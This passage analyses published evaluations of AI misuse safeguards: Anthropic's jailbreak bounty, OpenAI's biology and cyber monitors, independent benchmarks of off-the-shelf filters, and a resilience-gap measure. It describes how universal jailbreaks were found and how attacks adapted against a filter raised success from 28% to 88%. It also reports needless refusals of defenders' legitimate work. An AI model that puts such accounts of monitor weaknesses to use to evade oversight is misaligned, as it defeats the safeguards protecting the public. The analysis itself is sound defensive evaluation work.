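The rate of high-risk vulnerabilities falls nearly fourfold, from 1.87 to 0.505 per 100,000 attempts, but this does not by itself establish that the final system is harder to break than the first. The second rate is based on a single vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts, and its uncertainty interval includes the first rate. If the true rate had stayed at 1.87, testers would have been expected to find 3.7 vulnerabilities in that many attempts, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time.

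The three newer systems all read the whole exchange, and pooling them gives a firmer result of 8 finds in 993,000 attempts, or 0.81 per 100,000. If they were no better than the old system, a gap at least this large in their favour would arise by chance between 4% and 5% of the time. This is moderate evidence that reading the whole exchange helped, but little evidence either way on whether adding the probe made the system stronger still.

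Both calculations treat all attempts as equivalent, which they probably are not. The final system received about 114 attempts per hour of red teaming, so scripts probably sent many of them. A thousand small variations on a failing prompt add a thousand to the denominator but test hardly anything new. Anthropic also changed the test for the last two systems, replacing four of the eight questions and cutting the rewards for techniques that worked on fewer questions. The lower rewards may have discouraged people from reporting attacks that worked on six. The guarded model changed as well, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. The researchers argue that the classifiers matter far more than the model behind them, but the comparison cannot separate their effects.

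Anthropic also replayed past attacks, which gave it evidence from more than a handful of finds. It collected about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose work it had never used for training, and set every detector to flag 0.1% of WildChat to make them comparable. The probe did almost as well as the Haiku 4.5 classifier, with about 1.4% of attacks succeeding, and combining the two did substantially better than either alone. These results support the design, but the test had limitations. Anthropic chose the best weights for each combination on the same exchanges it used for scoring, although equal weights did nearly as well. The probe read Claude Sonnet 4 in this experiment, and a probe may behave differently on traffic unlike its training data. The attackers had also written their prompts against earlier defences and could not adapt to this one.

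The number of universal jailbreaks supports the same conclusion. Bounty participants found four against the separate input and output classifiers, after a self-reported average of 27 hours. They found one against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours, and none against either cascade. Anthropic also notes that the final system had the longest minimum time to a first high-risk vulnerability, 30 hours. That measure favors a system with only one discovered vulnerability, because the fastest of thirteen discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery. The mean discovery time was 33 hours for the cascade of two language models and longer for the exchange classifier.

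The strongest reason for caution, reported in a footnote, is that expert red teamers working outside the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of two language models, although nobody in the bounty did. They put in substantial effort and used automated tools. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in its bounty either, but that bounty had only about a third as many attempts. Anthropic thanks the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system, but does not attribute particular results to any of them.

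AISI also measures safeguards by how long experts take to break them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold increase in the time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse between two models released six months apart. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours. This is independent evidence that some safeguards now take longer to break, but AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Its hours can't be compared directly with those of Anthropic's bounty participants, since experts with better tools may need an afternoon for what takes a newcomer a week.

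## OpenAI's two-stage monitor for biology and cyber requests

OpenAI also screens exchanges in two stages. A fast classifier picks out everything related to biology, harmless or not, and a slower reasoning model then checks whether any of it is dangerous. In Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, both detectors score an exchange for harm. OpenAI introduced its biology monitor in July 2025, built a version for computer security in February 2026 and used both monitors for its GPT-6 Astra model that September.

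### How the stages divide the work

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document published with the model, describes the original version of the monitor. ChatGPT agent could browse the web and run programs for its users. OpenAI treated it as having "High" biological capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's counterpart to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. "High" means that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could give such help, but applied the safeguards as a precaution.

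OpenAI first drew up a threat taxonomy, a set of categories for biological content. "Biological weaponization" covers help that is unlikely to have a legitimate use. "High risk dual use" covers practical help with designing, modifying or spreading a self-replicating agent. Vaccine researchers may also need this kind of help. "Low risk dual use" covers general scientific explanations. OpenAI trained the model itself to refuse requests in the first category and to avoid giving detailed, actionable help with dual-use topics.

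The monitor runs on all of ChatGPT agent's traffic and checks user messages, calls to external tools and the final answer. If the topic classifier flags content as related to biology, the reasoning model assigns the response to a category, which determines whether the user may see it. OpenAI acknowledged that users could sometimes glimpse forbidden material in a summary of the agent's reasoning before the monitor blocked the answer, but thought such glimpses unlikely to contain enough detail to do harm.

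### What the published rates measure

OpenAI reported a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7% for the topic classifier, and a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7% for the reasoning monitor. The two pairs of figures come from very different tests.

The topic classifier's test set resembled live traffic and had synthetic labels, which normally means that a model, not a person, decided which items concerned biology. OpenAI then chose a threshold that gave a recall of at least 95% on this set, so the classifier was bound to meet that minimum there. The minimum is the closest thing in the card to a service-level objective for detection.

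OpenAI made the reasoning monitor's test set deliberately hard by including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual use. Biology experts labelled every example by hand and checked their judgements against one another. OpenAI did not state a minimum recall for this stage or the size of either test set. If the harder set contained 300 harmful examples, the margin of error on the 83.8% recall would be about ±4 percentage points.

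According to *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, these figures show moderate robustness, and sophisticated users may well evade the monitor more often. That worry is fair, but because the test was built partly from past failures, it probably understates how well the monitor handles ordinary harmful requests.

OpenAI also listed a "system reliability" above 99.9% for each stage. If this is the share of exchanges that get a verdict, a service with 10 million exchanges a day could leave up to 10,000 of them unscreened. This is ten times the number allowed in the earlier example of a coverage objective.

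### How errors combine

When the second stage sees only what the first passes on,

overall recall = R₁ × R₂

where R₁ is the share of harmful exchanges that the topic classifier passes on, and R₂ is the share of those that the reasoning monitor flags. The published figures give 0.960 × 0.838 = 0.804. Out of 1,000 harmful biology exchanges, the classifier would drop 40, the monitor would miss 156 of the remaining 960, and the pipeline would catch 804.

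This result assumes that R₁ is 96.0%, which may be wrong. That figure is the classifier's recall on all biology content, most of it presumably harmless. R₁ could be higher for ordinary harmful requests, because a plain request for help with a pathogen may be easier to recognise as biology than a passing question about a houseplant. It could be much lower if an attacker disguises the subject. If R₁ were 70%, overall recall would fall to 59% with no change in the reasoning monitor.

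Multiplying the two stages' recalls can also give the wrong overall recall, depending on how OpenAI measured the second stage. Suppose it ran the reasoning monitor on every example in the test set, including any that the topic classifier would have dropped. Overall recall is then the share of harmful examples that both stages catch. If the reasoning monitor also misses everything the classifier misses, that share is 83.8%. If they never miss the same example, it is 0.960 + 0.838 − 1, or 79.8%. Multiplying gives 80.4% because it treats the misses as independent. The range is narrow here, but it would be 54% to 70% if the classifier's recall were 70%. If OpenAI instead ran the whole pipeline and counted dropped examples as misses, 83.8% is already the overall recall, and multiplying would count those misses twice.

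Even without the monitor, the model gave safe answers to 87.9% of a set of difficult prompts written by red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. If the model and the monitor failed independently, 2.4% of such attacks would succeed (the model's 12.1% failure rate × the monitor's 19.6%). The true figure is probably higher, because wording that disguises a request's purpose may cause both to fail.

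Both stages also produce false alarms. For every 100 biology exchanges in the first test set, the topic classifier sent 96 to the reasoning monitor, along with about 34 exchanges on other subjects. Checking those 34 takes some computation but need not inconvenience anyone. A false alarm from the reasoning monitor can block a legitimate answer. How often that happens can't be calculated from the monitor's precision of 64.7% alone, because it also depends on the share of harmful examples in its test set. If half were harmful, the monitor wrongly flagged about 46% of the harmless ones; if a fifth were harmful, about 11%. Both rates would apply to borderline cases, and the rate for routine biology questions should be far lower.

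### The cyber version

OpenAI kept its biology safeguards for GPT-5 and also enabled them for the coding model GPT-5-Codex, according to the *GPT-5-Codex system card*. It then copied the two-stage design for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives results for this version. The last row of the table is calculated from the recall and precision above it.

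| | Biology, July 2025 | Cyber, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier, minimum recall | 95% | 90% |
| Topic classifier, measured recall | 96.0% | above 90% |
| Topic classifier, precision | 73.7% | not given |
| Reasoning monitor, recall | 83.8% | 77.8% on prompts, 88.8% on responses |
| Reasoning monitor, precision | 64.7% | 37.1% on prompts, 24.1% on responses |
| False alarms per 100 harmful items in the test set | 46 | 132 on prompts, 280 on responses |

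The test set for the cyber reasoning monitor was labelled by cybersecurity experts and again mixed past misses with borderline cases. Multiplying the recall of the two stages gives an overall recall of about 80% for responses and 70% for prompts, with the same reservations as before. Recall per exchange may be higher than either figure, because the monitor checks both the prompt and the response.

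Three out of four flags on responses were wrong in this test. OpenAI said it had accepted lower precision to catch more dangerous activity. It also softened the consequences of a flag. Its developer page, *Cyber Safety*, describes a fallback that sends high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills.

### What testers found before launch

OpenAI gave early versions of ChatGPT agent to two government institutes, CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain. AISI also received the reasoning monitor's chains of thought and the policy text, which ordinary attackers would not have. Over four rounds of attacks and patches, starting with an older model, AISI found seven universal jailbreaks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI reported that it had patched all seven and would send AISI the updated system for more testing, so when the system card was published,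 the evidence that the final patches worked came from OpenAI itself.

Other testers found less. FAR.AI spent 40 hours over two weeks and found three partial weaknesses, each of which let attacks past some layers but not all. It judged the system more resilient than comparable models it had tested, but warned that heavy reliance on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use could create a single point of failure. Sixteen biosafety experts made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI either fixed these or decided after review that its policy allowed the content. The experts also reported 25 cases in which the model seemed needlessly cautious.

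OpenAI tried to measure whether material that got through would help a novice. Contractors without biology backgrounds answered questions about creating two dangerous agents, with and without ChatGPT agent. For one, the average score was 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it. For the other, the scores were 36.9% and 37.8%. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, so it could easily have missed a modest one.

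The cyber monitor did less well in testing. OpenAI reported that red teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and found six that worked on all six test requests, plus 14 that worked on at least four. That averages 229 hours for each complete jailbreak, but AISI developed one in about 10 hours. OpenAI also noted that more skilled groups had succeeded faster.

Another group spent 2,151 hours looking for individual harmful exchanges that the monitor should have blocked, and expert labellers confirmed 132. OpenAI did not delay the launch over these results, arguing that the monitor was only one of several safeguards, and said it would fix the gaps over time. The confirmed misses gave it a new test set for later versions of the monitor. The red teamers had worked with earlier models and an earlier version of the policy, so the counts do not exactly describe the released system.

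### What happens to accounts

AISI's cyber jailbreak worked only with retries. It succeeded on 77.8% of the test requests when given up to 200 attempts at each. If every request were equally hard, this would imply a success rate of about 0.75% per attempt, or one in 133. An attacker using it would leave a long record of failed attempts before getting an answer, which the account-level layer is designed to detect.

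In 2025, OpenAI used automated systems and reviewers with expertise in biological threats to find and ban users who sought help with weapons. It also tried to stop them from returning under new accounts and said it might notify the police in extreme cases. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it recorded strikes by account. When the reasoning monitor flagged a session, OpenAI ran further automated analysis, followed by human review in certain high-risk cases.

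According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), by September 2026 an account that reached a defined risk threshold might get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human review. OpenAI could then add monitoring, block more of the account's requests, restrict its access or ban it. It had also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considered high-risk. OpenAI does not publish the thresholds or a target time for review.

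The 2025 card contains a looser commitment, in which OpenAI claimed that if the other safeguards failed, it would detect and respond to misuse before it led to severe harm. The company expected a biological attacker to need weeks or months, so a slow response could still meet this commitment. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI meets it without figures on how long reviews take.

OpenAI ran one test that followed harmful exchanges through to a decision, using two days of red-team traffic. Its enforcement process sent every red teamer active in that period to the high-risk queue, and staff reviewed and banned their accounts. This is good evidence that the parts of the process were connected, but people hired to attack a system all day are easier to notice than someone who sends one harmful request a week. OpenAI did not report how long the bans took or whether the reviewers knew about the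 test.

Low precision is a particular problem for this layer. OpenAI named it as a remaining risk for GPT-5.3-Codex because the extra reviews can delay finding malicious users.

### The monitor on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI extended its cyber safeguards to a general-purpose model in March 2026, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 system card* designates all three models in that family High in both biology and cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra remained High in biology but became the first OpenAI model to reach the next level, Critical, in cybersecurity. The details here describe Astra as of September 2026, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, an index of its system cards, lists newer documents, including one for GPT-6 Cyber.

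OpenAI kept the two stages but added classifiers to the first that read the model's internal activations. These now work alongside the text classifiers, and a flag from any classifier sends the exchange to the reasoning monitor. This should raise R₁, because an attacker has to get past all of them, but it also sends more harmless traffic to the second stage. In higher-risk uses, the activation classifiers can pause an answer while the model is writing it. A separate check then blocks the answer or lets it continue, which reduces the chance that a user reads the harmful part before the monitor reacts.

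The published measurements changed as well. The February card had already dropped the topic classifier's precision. The Astra card evaluates the two stages together instead of reporting recall and precision for each, and its account of the monitor no longer gives a minimum recall for the topic classifier. An end-to-end measurement is more useful to outsiders, who no longer have to guess how the stages' errors overlap. But the results can't be compared directly with earlier ones because they come from a new test set, which combines difficult cases from live traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples. OpenAI does report that the reasoning monitor performed about as well as GPT-5.5's. OpenAI's shorter *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, gives no recall or precision for the misuse monitor.

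The card still gives error rates for the model's own refusals. On OpenAI's biology tests, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe requests and 97.0% of dual-use requests, and avoided needless refusals on 97.8% of benign ones. In an outside test, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found that a safeguarded version of Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of benign ones. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 66.2% and 99%. Part of the gap between 99.8% and 82.9% may reflect disagreement about which requests deserve refusal.

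In SecureBio's test, Astra's safeguards caught more harmful requests than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but false alarms rose from about 1% to 4.7%. A stricter threshold alone could produce a change like this. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal spread, a common simplifying assumption, the averages of the two groups are 2.7 standard deviations apart for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.6 for Astra. By this estimate, Astra's safeguards flag more requests but are no better at telling harmful ones from harmless ones.

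OpenAI was checking fixes more systematically by this point. It replayed known jailbreaks, tested variations on them and searched automatically for new ones. One part of this work used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. The replays found no material regressions, but the searches found new jailbreaks that elicited help with developing software attacks. OpenAI added mitigations and continued testing them.

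Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. This result is not directly comparable with the six complete jailbreaks from February, which only had to produce forbidden content on six test requests. The criteria for Astra also considered how much a jailbreak weakened the model's abilities, measured for cyber on a benchmark of working software attacks. The card's sections on jailbreak testing do not mention a government institute.

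### Why cyber requests are harder to sort

In biology, OpenAI can block most detailed dual-use help and make exceptions for vetted organisations. The same approach causes more trouble in cybersecurity, where defenders routinely need to write an attack to prove that a flaw is real. In February 2026, logged-in users could use GPT-5.3-Codex's advanced cyber abilities by default, but those who frequently made high-risk requests had to verify their identity to keep that access. For Astra, OpenAI blocked users from searching for vulnerabilities on a large scale or developing multi-step attacks unless they belonged to its trusted-access programme.

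Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across leading models. OpenAI responded with Daybreak Blue, a tier that gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a group of testers would get Astra's advanced cyber abilities first, followed by Daybreak Blue users.

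That permission had a large effect in OpenAI's tests of defensive work. Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept attack under standard safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks of the kind that companies commission against themselves, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Whether the standard safeguards were right to stop those tasks depends on who was asking and whose computers were involved, which a classifier often cannot determine from the text.

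## Independent tests of off-the-shelf filters

A company that builds a product on someone else's model can add a filter that it buys, downloads or sets up by prompting a general language model. Outsiders can obtain the same filters and test many of them on the same prompts, which they cannot do with Anthropic's classifiers because Anthropic runs them only around its own models. Suppliers also publish results for their own filters, and OpenAI's results are detailed enough to check.

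### OpenAI's benchmark and a recall of zero

OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection*, a page in the documentation for its Guardrails software, describes a check that uses a language model to detect jailbreak attempts by the user in up to ten turns of a conversation. The model outputs a yes-or-no verdict and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The customer chooses the model and the score at which the check raises a flag.

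OpenAI tested four models on 4,000 conversations, half of them attacks. It drew the conversations at random from a pool of 31,106. One collection supplied three quarters of the attacks in that pool.

| Model | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | Median delay | 95th-percentile delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | 0.994 | 0.997 | 7.4 s | 12.2 s |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.813 | 0.000 | 7.1 s | 11.6 s |
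| gpt-4.1 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 3.0 s | 4.2 s |
| gpt-4.1-mini (default) | 0.928 | 0.000 | 1.5 s | 2.1 s |

Despite its AUROC of 0.928, the default model catches no attacks when the operator allows only 1% false positives. Coarse scores would explain this. If the model gives the same high score to nearly everything it classifies as an attack, the operator can only flag all of those conversations or none of them.

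OpenAI's precision figures support this explanation. Because the test contains equal numbers of attacks and harmless conversations,

false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

At 90% recall, gpt-4.1-mini has a precision of 0.968, which gives a false positive rate of about 3%. Precision is the same at 80% recall, which suggests that both figures come from one threshold. At 95% recall it drops to 0.500, which is what flagging every conversation would give. So gpt-4.1-mini seems to have one useful threshold, with a false positive rate of about 3%, and to flag nothing at any stricter one. A check with only that threshold would have an AUROC of (1 + 0.90 − 0.03) / 2 = 0.935, close to the listed figure. On a service with 10 million harmless exchanges a day, a 3% false positive rate means 300,000 false alarms a day.

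OpenAI does not state a target for delay. If a product promised a verdict within two seconds for 95% of conversations, none of the four models would meet that target, although the default would miss it by only 89 milliseconds. Both gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-4.1 would meet a five-second limit, but only gpt-4.1 could also hold false positives to 1%. The gpt-5 check would need a limit above 12 seconds. A product can hide some of this delay by running the check while the main model writes its answer, but it must hold the answer back until the verdict arrives.

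The near-perfect scores of gpt-4.1 should be treated with some caution, because it also wrote the harmless half of the test by expanding single prompts into five-turn dialogues, and a model may recognise its own style. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) describe a similar problem in *BELLS-O*, a benchmark of 33 filters. A small Mistral model caught about 97% of their harmful prompts, some of which another Mistral model had written. After an unrelated model paraphrased those prompts, the small model's score fell to 94%, while no other filter's score changed materially. Nobody has reported whether gpt-4.1 had a comparable advantage in OpenAI's test.

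The test also has too few harmless conversations (2,000) to check a false-positive limit as strict as 0.05%. OpenAI started these conversations from prompts without adversarial wording, so the test could not show whether the check flags innocent requests that look like jailbreaks.

### BELLS and the case for general models

In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) of the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) in Paris used BELLS, a benchmark designed to separate harm from the appearance of an attack. It sorts prompts by harmfulness (benign, borderline or harmful) and by adversariality, meaning whether the user asks directly or through a jailbreak. The benchmark has 990 direct prompts, divided equally among the three levels of harm, and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions.

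In January and February 2025, the researchers tested five specialised products and six general models. They told each general model to answer 1 if a prompt was harmful and 0 if it was benign, with no further training or policy text. The table of results uses the labels from CeSIA's *BELLS Leaderboard*, because the paper's main table swaps the headings of the two recall columns.

| System | Recall, jailbreak prompts | Recall, direct prompts | False positives, direct prompts | BELLS score |
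|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Grok 2 | 89.0% | 84.0% | 7.2% | 0.896 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 78.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.7% | 80.7% | 11.5% | 0.851 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60.5% | 76.4% | 0.7% | 0.839 |
| Mistral Large | 64.4% | 87.0% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo (NVIDIA) | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
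| LLM Guard (ProtectAI) | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| LangKit (WhyLabs) | 54.9% | 23.6% | 6.3% | 0.665 |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

Every general model outranked every specialised product. Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that detecting varied misuse requires general ability, and named the paper after the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones. GPT-4 had a clear lead, but the weaker general models did not. Mistral Large beat NeMo by 0.005, far less than the uncertainty in either score. NeMo is GPT-3.5, an older general model, with an elaborate prompt, so its result is better evidence about the age of the underlying model than about specialised training.

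The ranking also depends on how the researchers defined the score. According to *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, the blog post they published with the paper, recall on jailbreaks and recall on direct requests each count for a quarter, and avoiding false positives counts for half. A filter that flagged nothing would therefore score 0.500. LLM Guard scored 0.700 although it missed almost every direct harmful request.

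LLM Guard is meant to detect jailbreaks, but the post defends testing it on plain requests too, on the grounds that a real misuse filter has to handle both. Its results on jailbreak prompts are a more serious problem. It flagged 79.9% of the harmful ones, but CeSIA reports that it also flagged 80% of the benign ones, so its verdicts gave almost no information about whether a prompt was harmful. The BELLS score excludes these false alarms because the researchers considered a benign request in jailbreak form ambiguous. Counting them in place of false alarms on direct prompts would cut LLM Guard's score to about 0.30.

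General models had the same weakness to a lesser degree. GPT-4's flag rate was 83 percentage points higher for harmful requests than for benign ones on direct prompts, and 54 points higher on jailbreak prompts. Between the same two prompt types, the gap fell from 68 points to 7 for NeMo and from 55 to 12 for Lakera Guard.

Mariaccia and colleagues also found that models often answer requests that they classify as harmful when asked to judge them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet either did this or refused a request it considered benign on about 30% of prompts, and Mistral Large did so on more than half. A separate call to the same model can therefore catch requests that the model would otherwise answer, but it adds delay and may roughly double the computation. BELLS did not measure the delay or the extra computation.

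### How later filters have fared

Waibl and colleagues, including Mariaccia, did measure delay and cost in the 2026 benchmark. The best specialised filters had caught up with general models on plain harmful requests. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B caught 94.9% of 1,100 harmful prompts and flagged none of 300 benign ones. The best general model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5%, not a significant difference. Both results are better than any in the 2025 table, but the two benchmarks used different prompts, and the newer one left out borderline cases.

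By group median, the specialised filters were about five times faster. The difference matters most where accuracy is equal. When the filters judged model answers instead of user requests, Qwen3Guard and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same recall (95.8% and 95.4%) and neither raised a false alarm. Qwen3Guard averaged 0.13 seconds and GPT-5.2 averaged 1.12 seconds. At the measured prices, screening 10 million answers would cost about $860 with Qwen3Guard and $9,500 with GPT-5.2, and batch processing would reduce Qwen3Guard's cost to about $110. These delays are averages, so they don't show whether a filter meets a target for the slowest 5% of responses.

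Specialised filters did not always perform well. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 70.4% of the harmful requests, and Google's small ShieldGemma model caught 18.3%. Lakera Guard caught 89.6% but also flagged 20.3% of the benign prompts, which the researchers had chosen because they were plainly harmless. Even if a filter flagged none of 300 such prompts, that would not confirm a false positive rate below about 1%.

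General models also outperformed specialised detectors on jailbreaks. Across four collections, GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of attacks and flagged 15.9% of benign requests written like jailbreaks. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the attacks but flagged 81.9% of the benign requests. The median false positive rate was 50.4% for the specialised detectors and 14.2% for the general models.

Whether those are false alarms depends on what the operator wants to stop. Waibl and colleagues label a request by its content, so they count a request for a hot chocolate recipe as benign even in a jailbreak wrapper. An operator who wants to know which users are probing the system might want the flag, provided that it leads to an alert and not a refusal. Ordinary users seldom write such prompts, so 81.9% is a poor estimate of Lakera Guard's false positive rate in a normal product. The 20.3% rate on plain requests is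 more relevant, and it is still far too high for a filter that blocks requests.

Newer general models mostly improved by raising fewer false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of the benign jailbreak-style prompts, compared with 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, but caught about the same share of attacks. Accuracy also depended on the instructions given to the model. On plain requests, longer instructions raised Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 74.5% to 84.5% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9% to 86.1%. A published score for a general model therefore applies only to that model with the instructions used in the test, and a company that writes its own has to test again.

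Together, the two benchmarks support a narrower conclusion than the 2025 title suggests. A small specialised filter can now match a general model at recognising openly harmful requests, but a general model is better at judging the intent behind disguised ones. *BELLS-O* also claimed in an earlier abstract that specialised filters were about ten times cheaper for openly harmful requests. The revised paper drops that claim and attributes cost mainly to how the operator runs the filter.

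### What "at least one filter" means

Most jailbreak studies test attacks on a model without filters. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, put filters before and after the model, as a real product would, and counted an attack as passing only if neither the prompt nor the answer was flagged. They tested ten published attack methods on seven target models and six filters, using 417 harmful prompts and 417 benign ones on matching topics. They found that nearly every jailbreak technique could be detected by at least one filter, and inferred that earlier studies had probably overstated the practical danger of these attacks.

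Under an "or" rule, the pipeline flags an exchange if at least one filter does. Adding a filter can raise recall and the false positive rate, but it can't lower either. If three filters each catch 80% of attacks and flag 5% of harmless requests, and their errors are independent, the pipeline will catch 99.2% of attacks and flag about 14.3% of harmless requests.

| Rule for flagging | Recall | False positive rate |
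|---|---|---|
| One filter alone | 80% | 5% |
| Any of the three | 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2% | 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% |
| At least two of the three | 89.6% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.8³ = 51.2% | 0.05³ = 0.01% |

Real filters miss some of the same attacks, so combining them usually helps less than it would if their misses were independent. CeSIA tested a vote among three general-purpose models on 100 prompts. Recall was 94%, compared with 90% for the best single model. If half the prompts were harmful, the vote caught two more harmful prompts than that model did.

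The false alarms in the study by Xin and colleagues make the "or" rule look worse than it does in the table. The filters performed as follows on ordinary requests without jailbreaks.

| Filter | Recall | False positive rate | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation API | 77% | 5% | 0.46 s |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% | 0.03 s |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 0.22 s |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0.03 s |
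| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 40.67 s |
| o3 (general reasoning model) | 99% | 14% | 7.22 s |

PromptGuard flagged every benign prompt, so any set of filters that includes it will detect nearly every attack if one flag is enough, but will also flag every benign prompt. Under the same rule, the other five filters together would flag between 14% and 43% of the benign prompts, depending on how much their false alarms overlap, and about 36% if their false alarms were independent. The benign prompts shared sensitive topics with the harmful ones (a poem about the Holocaust, for instance), so false alarm rates on everyday traffic should be much lower.

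Results for filters other than PromptGuard also support the main finding. For every combination of attack and target model, o3 let through at most 9% of the attack prompts, whereas the OpenAI moderation filter let through up to 81%. But o3 took an average of seven seconds and cost almost one cent per exchange, or about $96,000 a day for 10 million exchanges. Many of the attacks were detectable by at least one filter, but a company could still miss them if it didn't run that filter.

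PromptGuard's 100% also conflicts with the 0.6% that BELLS measured for a Meta product of the same name. The two studies may have used different versions. This filter sorts prompts into benign, injected and jailbreak, so they may also have counted different labels as a flag. A company following a filter's documentation could make either choice without noticing, which is a good reason to run a few hundred harmless requests through the filter before launch.

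An "or" rule is most useful where a false alarm does little harm, as in the first stage of OpenAI's pipeline for GPT-6 Astra, where the reasoning monitor can still clear a flagged exchange. When five combined filters can each block on their own, a false alarm from any one of them blocks a harmless request with no later check to clear it.

### Attackers who can see the filter

Filters stop fixed attack sets more easily than attacks from people who adapt. Researchers usually develop a jailbreak against a model with no filter and keep the versions that make it answer, so they don't select for prompts that look innocent. A tester who later replays those prompts through a filter is using attacks that were not designed to evade it.

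In a small follow-up experiment, Xin and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation filter against one automated attack on one open model. The attack succeeded 97.6% of the time without the filter and 28.4% with it. The researchers then changed the attack to keep trying until the answer also passed the filter, and it succeeded 88.3% of the time. The filter had stopped about 71% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but it stopped only about 10% after this change. Adapting took little extra effort, as the average number of rounds rose from 2.0 to 3.4.

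The researchers call this analysis preliminary, and a stronger filter or target model might hold up better. Still, the experiment is especially relevant to off-the-shelf filters, because an attacker can download or subscribe to the same filter, practise against it in private, and then send the product only prompts that have already passed. The product's operator never sees the failed attempts, so account-level monitoring like OpenAI's can't count them. BELLS-O doesn't test this situation, because it doesn't include multi-turn attacks or attacks optimised against a particular system.

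### The resilience gap

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, measures how much attacks weaken a whole system, including any filters around the model. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, define its main measure as

resilience gap = rate of non-violating answers without attack − rate under attack

MLCommons sent 1,200 hazardous requests to each system, then sent jailbreak versions of the same requests, and a language model judged all the answers. An answer counted as non-violating if it contained nothing that the benchmark's safety standard forbids. Across 39 text models, the average rate of non-violating answers fell from 79.9% to 60.1% under attack, and every model did worse. MLCommons tested only models with openly available weights and did not name them.

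Goel and colleagues suggest that before release, a company set the largest gap it will accept for each type of hazard. This limit would be a service-level objective, although they propose no number. A company could also run the benchmark on its product with and without a filter to see how much the filter helps.

A target for the gap alone would be easy to misread. Sexual content had the smallest gap of the twelve hazards, 6.4 points, but also the lowest rate of non-violating answers both without attack (59.3%) and under attack (52.9%). The rate had less room to fall because it was already low without attack. The gap is also an unweighted average over all the attack methods, so adding ineffective methods makes it smaller, while a real attacker would choose whichever method worked best.

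The judge's mistakes also make the result harder to interpret. On a calibration set altered with the attack techniques, it passed 17.1% of the violating answers and wrongly failed 29.7% of the acceptable ones. If it failed acceptable answers at that rate everywhere, a model that never gave a violating answer would score only about 70%. The 39 models averaged 79.9% without attack, so the judge presumably makes fewer such mistakes on answers to ordinary requests. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from the judge wrongly failing more acceptable answers under attack, rather than from the models giving worse answers. Goel and colleagues regard the judge's accuracy as too low for a finished benchmark. They planned version 1.0 for early 2026, but MLCommons still listed the jailbreak benchmark as a draft in June of that year.

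The benchmark does not measure the tested systems' false positive rate, though the judge's 29.7% is easily mistaken for it. All 1,200 requests are hazardous, so a system that refused everything would have a perfect rate of non-violating answers in both conditions and a resilience gap of zero. Suppose one filter cuts a product's gap from 20 points to 5 and blocks 14% of harmless requests, while another cuts it to 8 and blocks 0.3%. Judged by the gap alone, the first filter is better. To measure false positives, the company would have to send both versions of the product a set of harmless requests and count the refusals.

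## Detectors that read a model's internal activations

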